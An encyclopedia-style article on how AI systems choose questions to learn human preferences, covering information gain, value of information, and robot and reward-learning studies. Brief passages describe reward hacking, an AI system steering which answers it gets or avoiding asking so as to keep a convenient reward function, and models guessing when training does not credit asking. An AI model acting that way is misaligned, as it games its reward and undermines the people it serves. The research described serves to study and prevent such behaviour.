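# Active learning of human values: which questions an AI should ask, and how to reward it for asking

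## How a machine can learn what people want by asking

Active learning of human values is an area of artificial intelligence (AI) research in which a system learns what people want by choosing questions to ask them. The system may ask a person to compare two answers, rate one, clarify an ambiguous request, or step in and help. Each question, or query, takes somebody's time and attention, and a badly chosen one tells the system nothing it could not have guessed.

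### Why a system has to ask

People rarely state everything they want. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to book a flight to London, which leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and how many layovers the traveller will accept. A more capable model would still lack these facts, because only the traveller knows them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem for a household robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. Users disagree about how fast it should reach and how far it should stay from obstacles, so no factory setting suits them all.

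Current AI agents handle unstated wishes badly. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine AI models on 74 web browser tasks, each given once in the wording of existing benchmarks and four more times as requests from invented users of different ages, incomes and habits. A user simulator, which is a language model playing the user, answered any questions. On average, the models met 68.9% of the requirements with the benchmark wording and 44.1% with the users' requests. On information-gathering tasks, where users left out the most, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked anything in more than 5% of runs. Of the 609 questions the models asked in all, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

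When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the invented users' requests barely changed, going from 0.434 to 0.421. The simulator's answers partly explain this, since 78% added details absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Unstated requirements were also the sole cause in only 17.1% of the runs that lost points. More often, the model had engaged with what the user said and still got it wrong. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that success would rise by 15.3 percentage points if agents with an underspecified goal received the information they request. The two results are compatible if asking helps little unless the agent gets the right fact.

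### Scarce answers, and what "active" means

Even systems that routinely ask people questions can get only a limited number of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots towards human preferences, annotators compare pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that predicts those judgements and scores the chatbot's outputs during further training. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat collecting comparisons as an experimental design problem, because human feedback is expensive and annotators differ in reliability. An assistant that asks its user questions is limited by the user's patience. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examined coding agents that asked a simulated user questions before starting work. As the agents asked more questions, their performance often levelled off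 or fell, and the burden on the user grew.

A passive learner trains on whatever data it is given, while an active learner chooses its next question based on the answers so far. Truong's Stanford lecture slides, *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, give the example of a robot that has to learn to cook a meal you like from only a few recipes.

Choosing questions well can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a device has to find its owner's preferred setting among 1,000, and the owner answers yes-or-no questions without mistakes. The device can find the setting in ten questions if each one halves the remaining range ("Is it higher than 500?"). Guessing single settings at random would take about 500 questions on average. Real people make mistakes, though, and much of the field's mathematics deals with that.

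### Reward functions, beliefs and noisy choices

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviours. It is the system's formal stand-in for what the person wants. Bıyık and colleagues use a simple one for robots. If Φ(ξ) lists measurable features of a movement ξ, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, then

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

where w lists how much the person cares about each feature, so that learning what the person wants comes down to learning w. For a chatbot, the function scores a response to a given prompt.

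The system does not know the right R, so it holds a belief, meaning a probability for each candidate reward function. After every answer it updates the belief by Bayes's rule:

P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) × P(R)

This shifts probability towards the candidates under which that answer was likely. To apply the rule, the system needs a value for P(answer | R), and for that it needs some model of how people answer. Most work assumes a noisy choice model, in which people usually pick the better option and err more often when the options are close in value. For two options A and B,

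P(person picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large β they almost always pick the better option. With β = 1, they have a 73% chance of picking the better option when the two rewards differ by 1, a 90% chance when they differ by 2.2, and a more than 99% chance when they differ by 5.

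The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons can never reveal an absolute level of reward. The model also oversimplifies people. Liu and colleagues point out that one fixed β per annotator does not account for the fact that the same person may judge some kinds of prompt well and others poorly. Annotators also differ in their values, and a method that pools them as if they shared one reward function can produce a biased estimate.

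### How much a question teaches

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a set of probabilities p it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin toss has one bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question is how much its answer reduces the entropy of the belief, averaged over the answers the person might give:

Gain = H(R) − average over answers of H(R | answer)

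Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, introduced this way of rating an experiment, building on Claude Shannon's work. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, developed measures of this kind for learning systems that select their own data. The same quantity has a second form, which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, put to use:

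Gain = H(answer) − average over R of H(answer | R)

That is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the true reward function. The two forms always give the same result, but this one is much easier to compute, because a comparison has only two possible answers, while a belief may range over infinitely many reward functions. The system also doesn't need to work out a new belief for every possible answer to every candidate question.

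In a small example of the subtraction, two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are equally likely, and the system can ask one of three questions, each answered "A" or "B".

| Question | Chance of "A" if R₁ is true | Chance of "A" if R₂ is true | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the system knew R | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Coin-toss | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
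| Known-answer | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the clear question, the person answers in line with their true reward function 90% of the time, as the noisy choice model predicts at a reward gap of 2.2. Before asking, the system considers both answers equally likely, so the answer carries one bit of uncertainty. The person's mistakes account for 0.47 of that bit, and the remaining 0.53 is information about R. The coin-toss question might offer two flights that differ only in seat colour. Its answer is just as unpredictable, but only because the person chooses at random, so hearing "A" leaves the belief at 50/50. With the known-answer question (would you like the plane to land safely?), both candidate reward functions predict the same reply, so the reply doesn't help the system choose between them.

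A system that asks wherever it is least able to predict the answer will rate the coin-toss question as highly as the clear one. Houlsby and colleagues describe a method with this flaw, maximum entropy sampling, which leaves out the subtraction. In toy demonstrations, such a rule repeatedly chose points where the data were noisy. Houlsby and colleagues' own method looks for questions on which each candidate confidently predicts an answer but the candidates' predictions differ. In the textbook terms Truong gives, uncertainty that more data can reduce is epistemic, and uncertainty that more data cannot reduce is aleatoric.

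The information gained from each question also shrinks as the person answers more of them. Suppose the person answers "A" to the clear question, which moves the belief to 90/10 in favour of R₁. Asking an equally reliable question of the same kind, with errors independent of the first, now gains only 0.21 bits. Each gain therefore depends on the earlier questions and answers, and finding the best sequence of questions is in general computationally intractable. Systems usually pick the best next question, wait for the answer and pick again. Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that this short-sighted rule can come close to the optimum.

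The calculation also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, and MacKay warned that this assumption may be the main weakness of such measures. If the person in the example wants something that neither R₁ nor R₂ describes, the calculation still assigns the clear question 0.53 bits, even though its answer would make the machine more confident in a wrong candidate.

### What an answer is worth

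Lindley meant his measure for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than a decision. An assistant usually has a decision to make, so the relevant quantity is the value of information, which is how much better the decision will turn out, on average, once the assistant has the answer. Dong and colleagues credit this idea from decision theory to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). In Howard's example, a construction company is bidding for a contract. The most it should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid is the difference between its expected profit with the tip and its expected profit without it.

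Let b be the belief and U(R, a) the worth of action a when R is the true reward function. If the system acts at once, the best it can expect is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(R) U(R, a)

and the value of asking question q is

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) × V(belief after that answer) − V(b)

The system should ask when the value of the answer exceeds the burden on the person of giving it. For the clear question above, suppose each reward function has one matching action, which earns 1 if that function is correct and 0 otherwise. Acting at once earns 0.5 on average and acting on the answer earns 0.9, so the answer is worth 0.4. If the rewards were ten times larger, the answer would be worth 4, but the information gain would still be 0.53 bits. With the original rewards, suppose the system also had a safe action that earned 0.95 under either reward function. It would take that action whatever the person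 replied, so the answer would be worth nothing, though the information gain would be the same.

After one "A", the system picks the action that suits R₁ and expects 0.9. If it asked the same question again, a second "A" would confirm that choice, and a "B" would return its belief to 50/50, where the same action is still as good as any other. Since neither answer would give it a reason to switch, the second question is worth nothing, even though it provides 0.21 bits of information. But planning to ask twice more, and to switch if both answers are "B", would raise the expected result to 0.972. A system that looks only one question ahead can therefore stop asking too early.

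Houlsby and colleagues grant that most learners ultimately aim to perform well, but there are two reasons to use information gain instead of expected improvement in performance. Expected improvement can take a lot of computation to calculate, and the designer may not know in advance which decisions the system will face. The second reason applies to a reward model that will score millions of unforeseen responses. When an assistant has one flight to book, the decision is already known, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the assistant weigh each question against acting without asking.

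### Three problems

The formulas can score any candidate question, but someone has to supply the candidates, a model of how people answer them, and a belief about what people want in a form that a computer can handle. Errors in any of these directly affect which question the system chooses. A robot that asks people to compare movements and a laboratory that asks them to compare chatbot responses face this problem on very different scales.

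A system needs a reason to ask good questions. The value of information provides one only if the system accurately represents its uncertainty about what the person wants and chooses its actions on that basis. A language model isn't guaranteed to do this. If its training rewards finished answers and gives no credit for asking a question or admitting doubt, guessing may earn more reward.

The remaining problem is how to stop the system from steering the answers. In the standard theory, if asking takes no time or resources, an answer can never have negative value, because the system can ignore it. This result assumes that the true reward function doesn't change while the system asks about it. If the system is instead scored by whichever reward function it ends up with, and its actions affect which one that is, it may score highest by asking whoever will give the convenient answer or, as in the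 thought experiment Cake or Death, by not asking at all.

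## A robot that picks questions people can answer

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues used information gain to choose questions for robots that learn from comparisons. The robot shows a person two or more movements, asks which is best, and uses the answer to update its belief about w, the weights in the reward function. Guiding a robot through the right movement by hand is often difficult, particularly when its arm has many joints, and picking a favourite takes much less effort. But a choice between two movements gives the robot at most one bit of information, so it matters which two it shows.

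### Volume removal and its flaw

A popular method at the time was volume removal. The system's belief can be represented as a total weight of 1, spread over all the candidate reward functions. When the person answers, the system uses Bayes's rule to multiply each candidate's weight by the probability of that answer under that candidate. The total drops below 1, and the system then scales it back up. Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected drop in total weight before rescaling.

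Let p be the probability, under the current belief, that the person picks the first of two movements. That answer would remove 1 − p of the weight, and the other answer would remove p, so

Expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is highest when p is one half, where it equals 0.5. Now suppose the robot shows the same movement twice. The person has no basis for choosing, so every candidate predicts a 50/50 answer and loses half its weight whatever the person answers. The question gets the top score of 0.5, but after rescaling, the belief is unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a comparison of identical movements is always among the best possible questions by this measure. They believed volume removal had worked in practice because the best question is hard to find, and optimisers tended to settle on other questions that happened to be more informative.

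Even when the two movements differ, the difference may be too small to see. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that must learn how fast to reach for a plate and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Using volume removal, the robot splits the range in half and asks whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Although a perfect judge could answer, a person watching the arm could not see the difference.

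A simplified version shows how the two measures differ. Suppose the person's ideal speed is either 3 or 7 metres per second, with equal probability, and a movement loses one point of reward for each metre per second it is above or below the ideal. With β = 1 in the noisy choice model, three possible questions compare as follows.

| Speeds shown | Picks the first speed if the ideal is 3 | Picks the first speed if the ideal is 7 | Volume removed | Information gain |
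|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.5 | 0.007 bits |
| 3 and 7 | 98% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.87 bits |

Volume removal gives these questions the same score because the robot is equally unable to predict the answer to each. Information gain also subtracts the person's own uncertainty, so a choice between identical movements gets the lowest possible score. The 3-or-7 question scores highest because the person can answer it confidently whichever speed they like. Bıyık and colleagues didn't have to add a separate bonus for easy questions, since hard ones already score badly.

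### Choosing, updating and stopping

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, set out the whole procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. Start with a belief about w. The robot can treat all weights as equally likely, or begin with a few demonstrations and favour weights under which those demonstrations earn a high reward.
2. Draw a sample of possible weights from the belief. The 2019 experiments used 100.
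3. Go through a bank of possible questions. For each one, use the noisy choice model to predict the answer under every sampled w, calculate the information gain, and subtract the cost of asking.
4. If even the best question has a negative score, stop.
5. Otherwise ask it, update the belief with the answer, and go back to step 2.

Estimating the gain takes about as much computing as volume removal. The cost in step 3 can stand for the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the comparison is to interpret. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop exactly when every remaining question's cost exceeds its gain. The proof relies on the fact that several answers together never provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. If the best single question's gain is 0.1 bits less than its cost, the combined gain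 of any three questions must be at least 0.3 bits less than their combined cost.

That proof assumes the later questions are fixed in advance, but the robot chooses each one after hearing the previous answer. An answer can make a previously poor question worth asking, so the rule can in principle stop too early. The same problem affects the claim that picking the best next question each time produces a nearly optimal sequence. The 2019 paper presented this claim as a theorem, but the 2020 paper withdrew it because information gain lacks the mathematical property this guarantee requires when questions depend on earlier answers.

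The rule is also difficult to apply in practice, because it subtracts a penalty from a number of bits, and somebody has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's attention is worth. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users, found the penalty at which the robot would have stopped once its learning levelled off, and used the average for 100 new simulated users. The robot then stopped close to the best moment in all four test environments.

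### Tests with simulated and real people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four environments: an abstract control problem, a simulated car driving near another vehicle, a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a simulated Fetch robot, which has a mobile base and an arm, reaching among obstacles. In each, they created 100 artificial users with random weights, whose answers followed the noisy choice model. The robot chose its questions from 500,000 pairs of randomly generated movements. In every environment, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal, and the users made fewer mistakes.

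They also tried giving users a third answer, "About Equal". In their model, a user who sees two identical movements gives this answer 46% of the time, and one who sees a reward gap of 3 gives it 10% of the time. Bıyık and colleagues report these average numbers of wrong answers per user:

| Environment | Information gain | Volume removal | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
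|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

With the extra option, volume removal no longer gives a pair of identical movements the top score, but the robot still learned faster with information gain. Information gain's questions were only slightly easier to answer than random ones, because random pairs are often easy to tell apart. But random pairs aren't chosen for what the robot still has to learn.

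Simulated users who follow the noisy choice model are an easy test for a method that assumes it. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in a random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings. Volume removal produced more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in driving and tossing. In those two settings, participants also watched the movement each method had learned and preferred the one learned through information gain.

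Participants ranked the features by importance before they began, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. A household user would not do this. The method also depends on the choice model correctly predicting which questions a person finds easy to answer, which Bıyık and colleagues name as its main limitation.

Another objection is that information gain wastes questions by trying to pin down every weight. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, by Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues including Bıyık, argues that some weights don't matter for the task. If a robot will work on a table with nothing to knock over, its user's feelings about obstacles make no difference to what it does. The paper's method picks the question after which the reward functions that remain plausible should agree best on something the designer cares about, such as how they rank the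 movements the robot will actually make. Much like the value of information, it counts an answer only if it changes something that matters later. In one test, a simulated robot learned where to hold a spoon for a patient from questions about one model of robot arm, then had to apply this to another model. In another, the system learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and applied what it learned to a philosophy forum. The method beat information gain in all three test domains, by up to 85%, though all the answers came from simulated people.

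### What people infer from a robot's questions

A person who answers a robot's questions also draws conclusions from them about what the robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes a robot that has learned to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that leaves them scattered. The answer would help the robot learn which height the person prefers, but the person would reasonably conclude that the robot still doesn't know how to stack.

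Habibian and colleagues model this reaction. They describe what the robot has learned by a list z, which gives the average value of each feature in the movements it would now make and how much that value varies. People, they assume, expect the robot's questions to resemble its current behaviour:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and the spread of the features in the movements shown. If both movements stack the dishes and differ only in height, the person concludes that the robot is sure about stacking and unsure about height. The robot can therefore choose questions based on a combination of the information it will gain and the probability that the person correctly understands what it knows.

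An online survey of 50 people supported the basic assumption. Respondents watched videos of a robot asking questions and rated how well it understood each of three preferences, and on average they correctly identified which ones it was unsure about. These questions had been picked to be as revealing as possible, so the survey didn't show that people interpret ordinary questions correctly. In simulations, purely informative questions gave the user no better idea of what the robot had learned than random questions did. The robot learned about as slowly from purely revealing questions as from random ones, while the mixture did well both at teaching the robot and at showing the user what it had learned.

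Ten people then taught a real Fetch arm three tasks with each method. They rated the mixed questions as easier, more revealing and better focused, but saw no significant difference between the methods in what the robot finally learned. Ten others did a task in which the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants correctly identified what the robot had failed to learn when it asked mixed questions, but were unsure whether it had learned anything at all when it asked purely informative ones.

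The most practical result came from letting people decide when to stop teaching. The robot had usually learned to carry and stack the dishes after two to four questions. People who got purely informative questions never felt confident enough to put it to work and answered all twelve, while those who got mixed questions typically stopped after about six. As the robot becomes more certain, the information gain shrinks towards zero, and the mixed method asks questions mainly to show people what the robot has learned. This complicates the stopping rule above, because a rule that counts only the robot's information gain would cut those questions, although they helped people see that they could stop. Each study had only ten participants, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

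### When a less reliable teacher helps

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a person's mistakes can be useful when the system has several people to choose from. In their model, all teachers have the same reward function and differ only in their reliability, β, which the system knows.

Suppose the system already knows that A is better than B but not whether the gap in reward is 1 or 2. A very reliable teacher, with β = 10, would pick B about once in 22,000 answers if the gap were 1 and practically never if it were 2. Either way the system hears "A" every time and learns nothing about the size of the gap. A teacher with β = 1 picks B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 12% of the time if it is 2, so this teacher's error rate shows how strong the preference is. Rearranging the noisy choice formula gives

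R(A) − R(B) = (1/β) ln [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of answers that go to A. The system needs a lot of answers to estimate p, since one answer from the less reliable teacher provides only about 0.03 bits in this example.

When the system doesn't yet know which option is better, a reliable teacher is more useful. Barnett and colleagues' algorithm handles both situations. For each teacher, it calculates how far the system's belief would be from the truth, on average, after that teacher's answer. It then asks the teacher for whom this distance is smallest. They didn't use volume removal to choose teachers because, by the formula given earlier, it would give the highest score to a teacher with β = 0, who answers every question at random.

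The algorithm was tested on a simulated restaurant recommender that had to learn how much people care about cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. It had 100 random pairs of restaurants to ask about and 21 teachers to ask, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4. Over 100 runs, it learned more accurately than systems that always asked the most reliable teacher, picked teachers at random, or always asked a teacher with β = 1. It began with reliable teachers and moved towards less reliable ones as it became more certain which way each preference went.

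This result depends on the pairs being random. A system that designs its own questions could learn the strength of a preference from a careful teacher by asking about trade-offs, such as whether a slightly dirtier restaurant with much spicier food would be better. The result also depends on mistakes following the formula exactly. If some teachers like different food, the system will mistake a real disagreement for a sign that two restaurants are nearly equal. Barnett and colleagues leave differing tastes and unknown β values to later work. Their system at least picks teachers to learn preferences accurately, rather than to get convenient answers.

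### Asking about what the person taught badly

Demonstrations can give a robot a useful start, and Bıyık and colleagues (2020) argue that it should collect them before asking questions. But people can't attend to everything at once. Someone guiding a robot's arm to carry a mug past a laptop may concentrate on the laptop and forget about the person sitting nearby. The robot then gives the careless part of the demonstration as much weight as the careful part, and has to use its first questions to correct the error.

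Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, correct the robot's belief about feature weights before it asks its first question. Their system uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to separate features the person taught well from those they taught poorly, and a language model to identify features that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to an apple. It keeps what the demonstrations suggested about the well-taught features, treats all weights for the poorly taught ones as equally plausible, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. When the system then chooses questions by ordinary information gain, it asks about the poorly taught features, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about them.

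The system can also explain each question by telling the person which feature it is uncertain about and asking them to focus on that feature. It then updates its belief as though the person had considered nothing else.

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying a cup of coffee near a laptop. In each case, the demonstrations taught one or two features poorly. They scored each method by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. Across 20 combinations, the corrected belief beat standard information gain, which started from the uncorrected demonstrations, by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The headline figure of 30.8% was the largest gain. It came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction the utensil pointed. When the system wrongly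 classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and started at a disadvantage.

In simulation, when one feature had been poorly taught, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the questions went on. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others, and the system gradually gave that feature too much weight.

In the user study, 12 people answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks, under all four combinations of corrected or uncorrected belief and with or without explanations. Correcting the belief and adding explanations improved what the robot learned by similar amounts, and doing both improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale. But the researchers had told participants what the robot should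 care about, and had given the robot simulated demonstrations and the correct list of poorly taught features. The study therefore tested how well people can convey assigned aims once the robot has that list, but not how well the robot can identify those features itself or how people express their own wishes.

After ten questions had been answered in simulation, Merker and colleagues also ran the learned movements on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations did not account for the distance to a cat, the movements learned with standard information gain still brought the knife noticeably closer to the cat than those learned with the corrected method.

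Participants in the user study found the questions easier with explanations but didn't clearly prefer having them. One said that knowing what the robot was unclear about made it easier to teach, while another liked balancing the features themselves. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should widen its instructions as it settles each feature, but they haven't worked out when, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

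## Asking about imagined outcomes and candidate goals

Besides asking which of two movements a person prefers, a system can ask them to choose between candidate reward functions or to judge events that have never happened. To explain why this might help, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward function for an assistant that buys flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight.

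Alice tries out her reward function on a sample of flights. When it counts only price, the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The assistant then picks a $7 nonstop flight, the best one available, and she thinks she has finished. She has forgotten about overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one during testing. The next time she uses it, it buys a cheap overnight flight that she would have paid more to avoid.

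An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, assuming only that the function produces good behaviour in the situations she tested. The assistant therefore stays uncertain about overnight flights, which is better than being wrongly confident, but it doesn't learn what she thinks of them. To find out, Mindermann and colleagues' system asks her to choose between two reward functions, both of which ignore stops. The first would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight from the sample, and the second an $8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither flight, but she dislikes the $8 one less, so she picks the second function.

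### From a choice to a belief

The system interprets her choice with a version of the noisy choice model. If w is one of the reward functions on offer,

P(Alice picks w) ∝ exp(β × the true reward she expects from what the assistant does under w)

This rates each function by the behaviour it produces, so Alice can look at the flights and doesn't need an opinion about the weights.

Suppose the $6 and $8 flights have the same number of stops, β is 1, and the system assigns equal probabilities to avoiding a night flight being worth $3 or nothing to Alice. If it is worth $3, the $6 flight is as bad for her as a $9 daytime one, and she picks the $8 flight 73% of the time. If it is worth nothing, she picks the $8 flight 12% of the time. If she picks the $8 flight, Bayes's rule raises the probability that she dislikes night flights from 50% to 86%.

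If the system had also offered a function that buys the $7 nonstop flight, Alice would nearly always have picked it, whatever she thinks of flying overnight. Naming only the best option therefore reveals little about how she would trade off the others. A perfectly reliable person who names the best of ten reward functions can give only ten possible answers. Comparing the functions in pairs would eventually reveal her full ranking, out of about 3.6 million possible orders. The ranking below her top choice matters when the assistant shops somewhere that doesn't sell the $7 flight.

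A question can also offer more than two functions. To find the best set of five from a pool of 100, the system would have to score about 75 million sets. Instead, it starts with one function at random and keeps adding whichever function most raises the expected information gain until the set is full. This takes no more than about 500 calculations, and in tests it worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random sets.

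Alice may find it hard to compare two reward functions that differ on many features. Mindermann and colleagues therefore also tried questions in which the system fixes most of the weights and Alice sets the remaining one, two or three. They imagine her moving sliders and watching the assistant's behaviour change.

### How much the choice of question helped

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated user who followed the choice model with β = 0.5. In one task, the system chose among 100 flights, each with 20 features. In the other, an agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and some to avoid. The system asked 20 questions about a single training environment and usually kept a belief over a million candidate reward functions. After each answer, the researchers measured its regret, the reward it lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in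 100 new environments.

Well-chosen questions led to substantially lower regret than random questions, and the advantage grew with more questions. Mindermann and colleagues think this is because a random question rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains. In a smaller test with 10,000 candidates, it took as few as five questions for even random short lists to overtake standard inverse reward design, in which the user picks from the full list. The full list did better on the first question because it quickly identified the best behaviour in the training environment. It might therefore make sense to begin with a long list and move to short ones.

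In another experiment, the user's true reward function included hundreds of interactions between features, while the questions offered only simple weighted sums. The system could still learn the true function as long as its candidate reward functions allowed for interactions. When they didn't, it became confident in the wrong answer and did badly in new environments, the danger MacKay warned about.

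The method also can't learn about features that are missing from the training environment. If Alice's sample had contained no overnight flights, no pair of reward functions could have revealed what she thinks of them.

### Inventing behaviour to ask about

One way around this is to make up the missing situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called ReQueST. The system first uses recordings of past behaviour to learn a simulator, which predicts what will happen after each action. It then invents sequences of events and shows them to a person, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. This lets the person label dangerous events, such as a car driving off a cliff, without their having to happen. A group of neural networks learns to predict the labels, and their average prediction serves as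 the reward model.

Ideally, the system would invent the behaviour with the highest value of information. Calculating that value would require knowing where the agent will eventually work and how it would act after every possible answer. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler criteria, and their system invents one behaviour for each criterion in every round.

| Criterion | What the system maximises | What the labels provide |
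|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The average difference between each network's prediction and the group's | Answers where the networks disagree |
| High reward | The total predicted reward | Corrections to behaviour that the model wrongly rates as good |
| Low reward | The total predicted reward with its sign reversed | Examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Novelty | The distance from behaviour the person has already labelled | Coverage of areas where the networks' uncertainty estimates are poor |

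The first criterion calculates the difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second guards against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a mistake in the reward model. If the system finds the mistake and shows it to the person, they can correct it before anyone uses the agent.

This happened in a simple navigation task with a goal and a trap. The initial data showed an agent moving up and to the right until it reached the goal, so the reward model wrongly predicted that going further in that direction would be good. The first high-reward behaviours the system invented went far past the goal, and the simulated user labelled them neutral. Later, the high-reward behaviours clustered inside the goal, the low-reward ones inside the trap, and the uncertain ones around the edges of both.

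Reddy and colleagues then started the agent in the opposite corner, near the trap. Its reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison systems, which could ask only about what they had done during training, learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately put the trap where a training agent would rarely go. When the agent started from the same place as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison systems and sometimes worse.

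Invented behaviour can also be too strange to judge. ReQueST therefore maximises

criterion + λ log p(behaviour)

where p is how probable the behaviour is according to the simulator, and a larger λ makes the result more realistic. The navigation task needed λ = 0, because no realistic single step from the training start would reach the trap. In a car racing game, such freedom produced incomprehensible scenes, and the system learned best when every invented drive was physically possible in the simulator. The most useful criterion varied too. Removing the uncertainty criterion hurt performance in navigation, while removing the low-reward criterion did the most damage in car racing, where the comparison systems rarely drove off the road.

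Reddy and colleagues didn't check whether information gain would have been a better measure of uncertainty than disagreement between networks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested both, along with entropy, on neural reward models that learn from comparisons. Information gain worked best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. Entropy's last place fits the earlier coin-toss example, since entropy also counts uncertainty from a person's own indecision.

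ReQueST still carries some risk, because its simulator needs training data. Reddy and colleagues trained it on random actions, which can be unsafe in the real world. They suggest using careful human demonstrations instead, and point out that one simulator can be reused for many later tasks.

### Questions that change no decision

Even a safe question can waste a person's time. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that fetches food and can take only four steps. It knows where to find an apple, some corn, a cherry and a pear, but not how much the person likes each. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn. A system that wanted to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

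The most informative question is sometimes useless. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract example, restated here with meals and the same numbers. Suppose a robot has to serve breakfast and dinner. At breakfast, porridge is worth either 5 or 7 points to the person, with equal probability, and toast is certainly worth 1. At dinner, soup and salad are each independently worth 3 points with 90% probability and 2 points otherwise. The robot may ask for an exact rating of one dish.

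Asking about porridge provides one bit of information, the most any of these questions can provide. But porridge beats toast either way, so the robot will serve it and the answer is worth nothing. Asking about soup provides only 0.47 bits, but if soup turns out to be worth 2, the robot can switch to salad. Being able to switch raises the expected value of dinner from 2.9 to 2.99, so the answer is worth 0.09 points.

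Lindner and colleagues' method, IDRL, focuses on questions like the one about soup. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and G(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to earn. The method works like this:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and find the best policy for each. These are the policies that could plausibly be optimal.
2. Find the two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which the system is most uncertain about the difference G(π₁) − G(π₂).
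3. Ask the question whose answer should provide the most information about that difference.

In the meal example, one plausible policy serves porridge and soup, and the other serves porridge and salad. The value of porridge cancels out when the system subtracts one policy's total value from the other's, so a question about that value has an information gain of zero.

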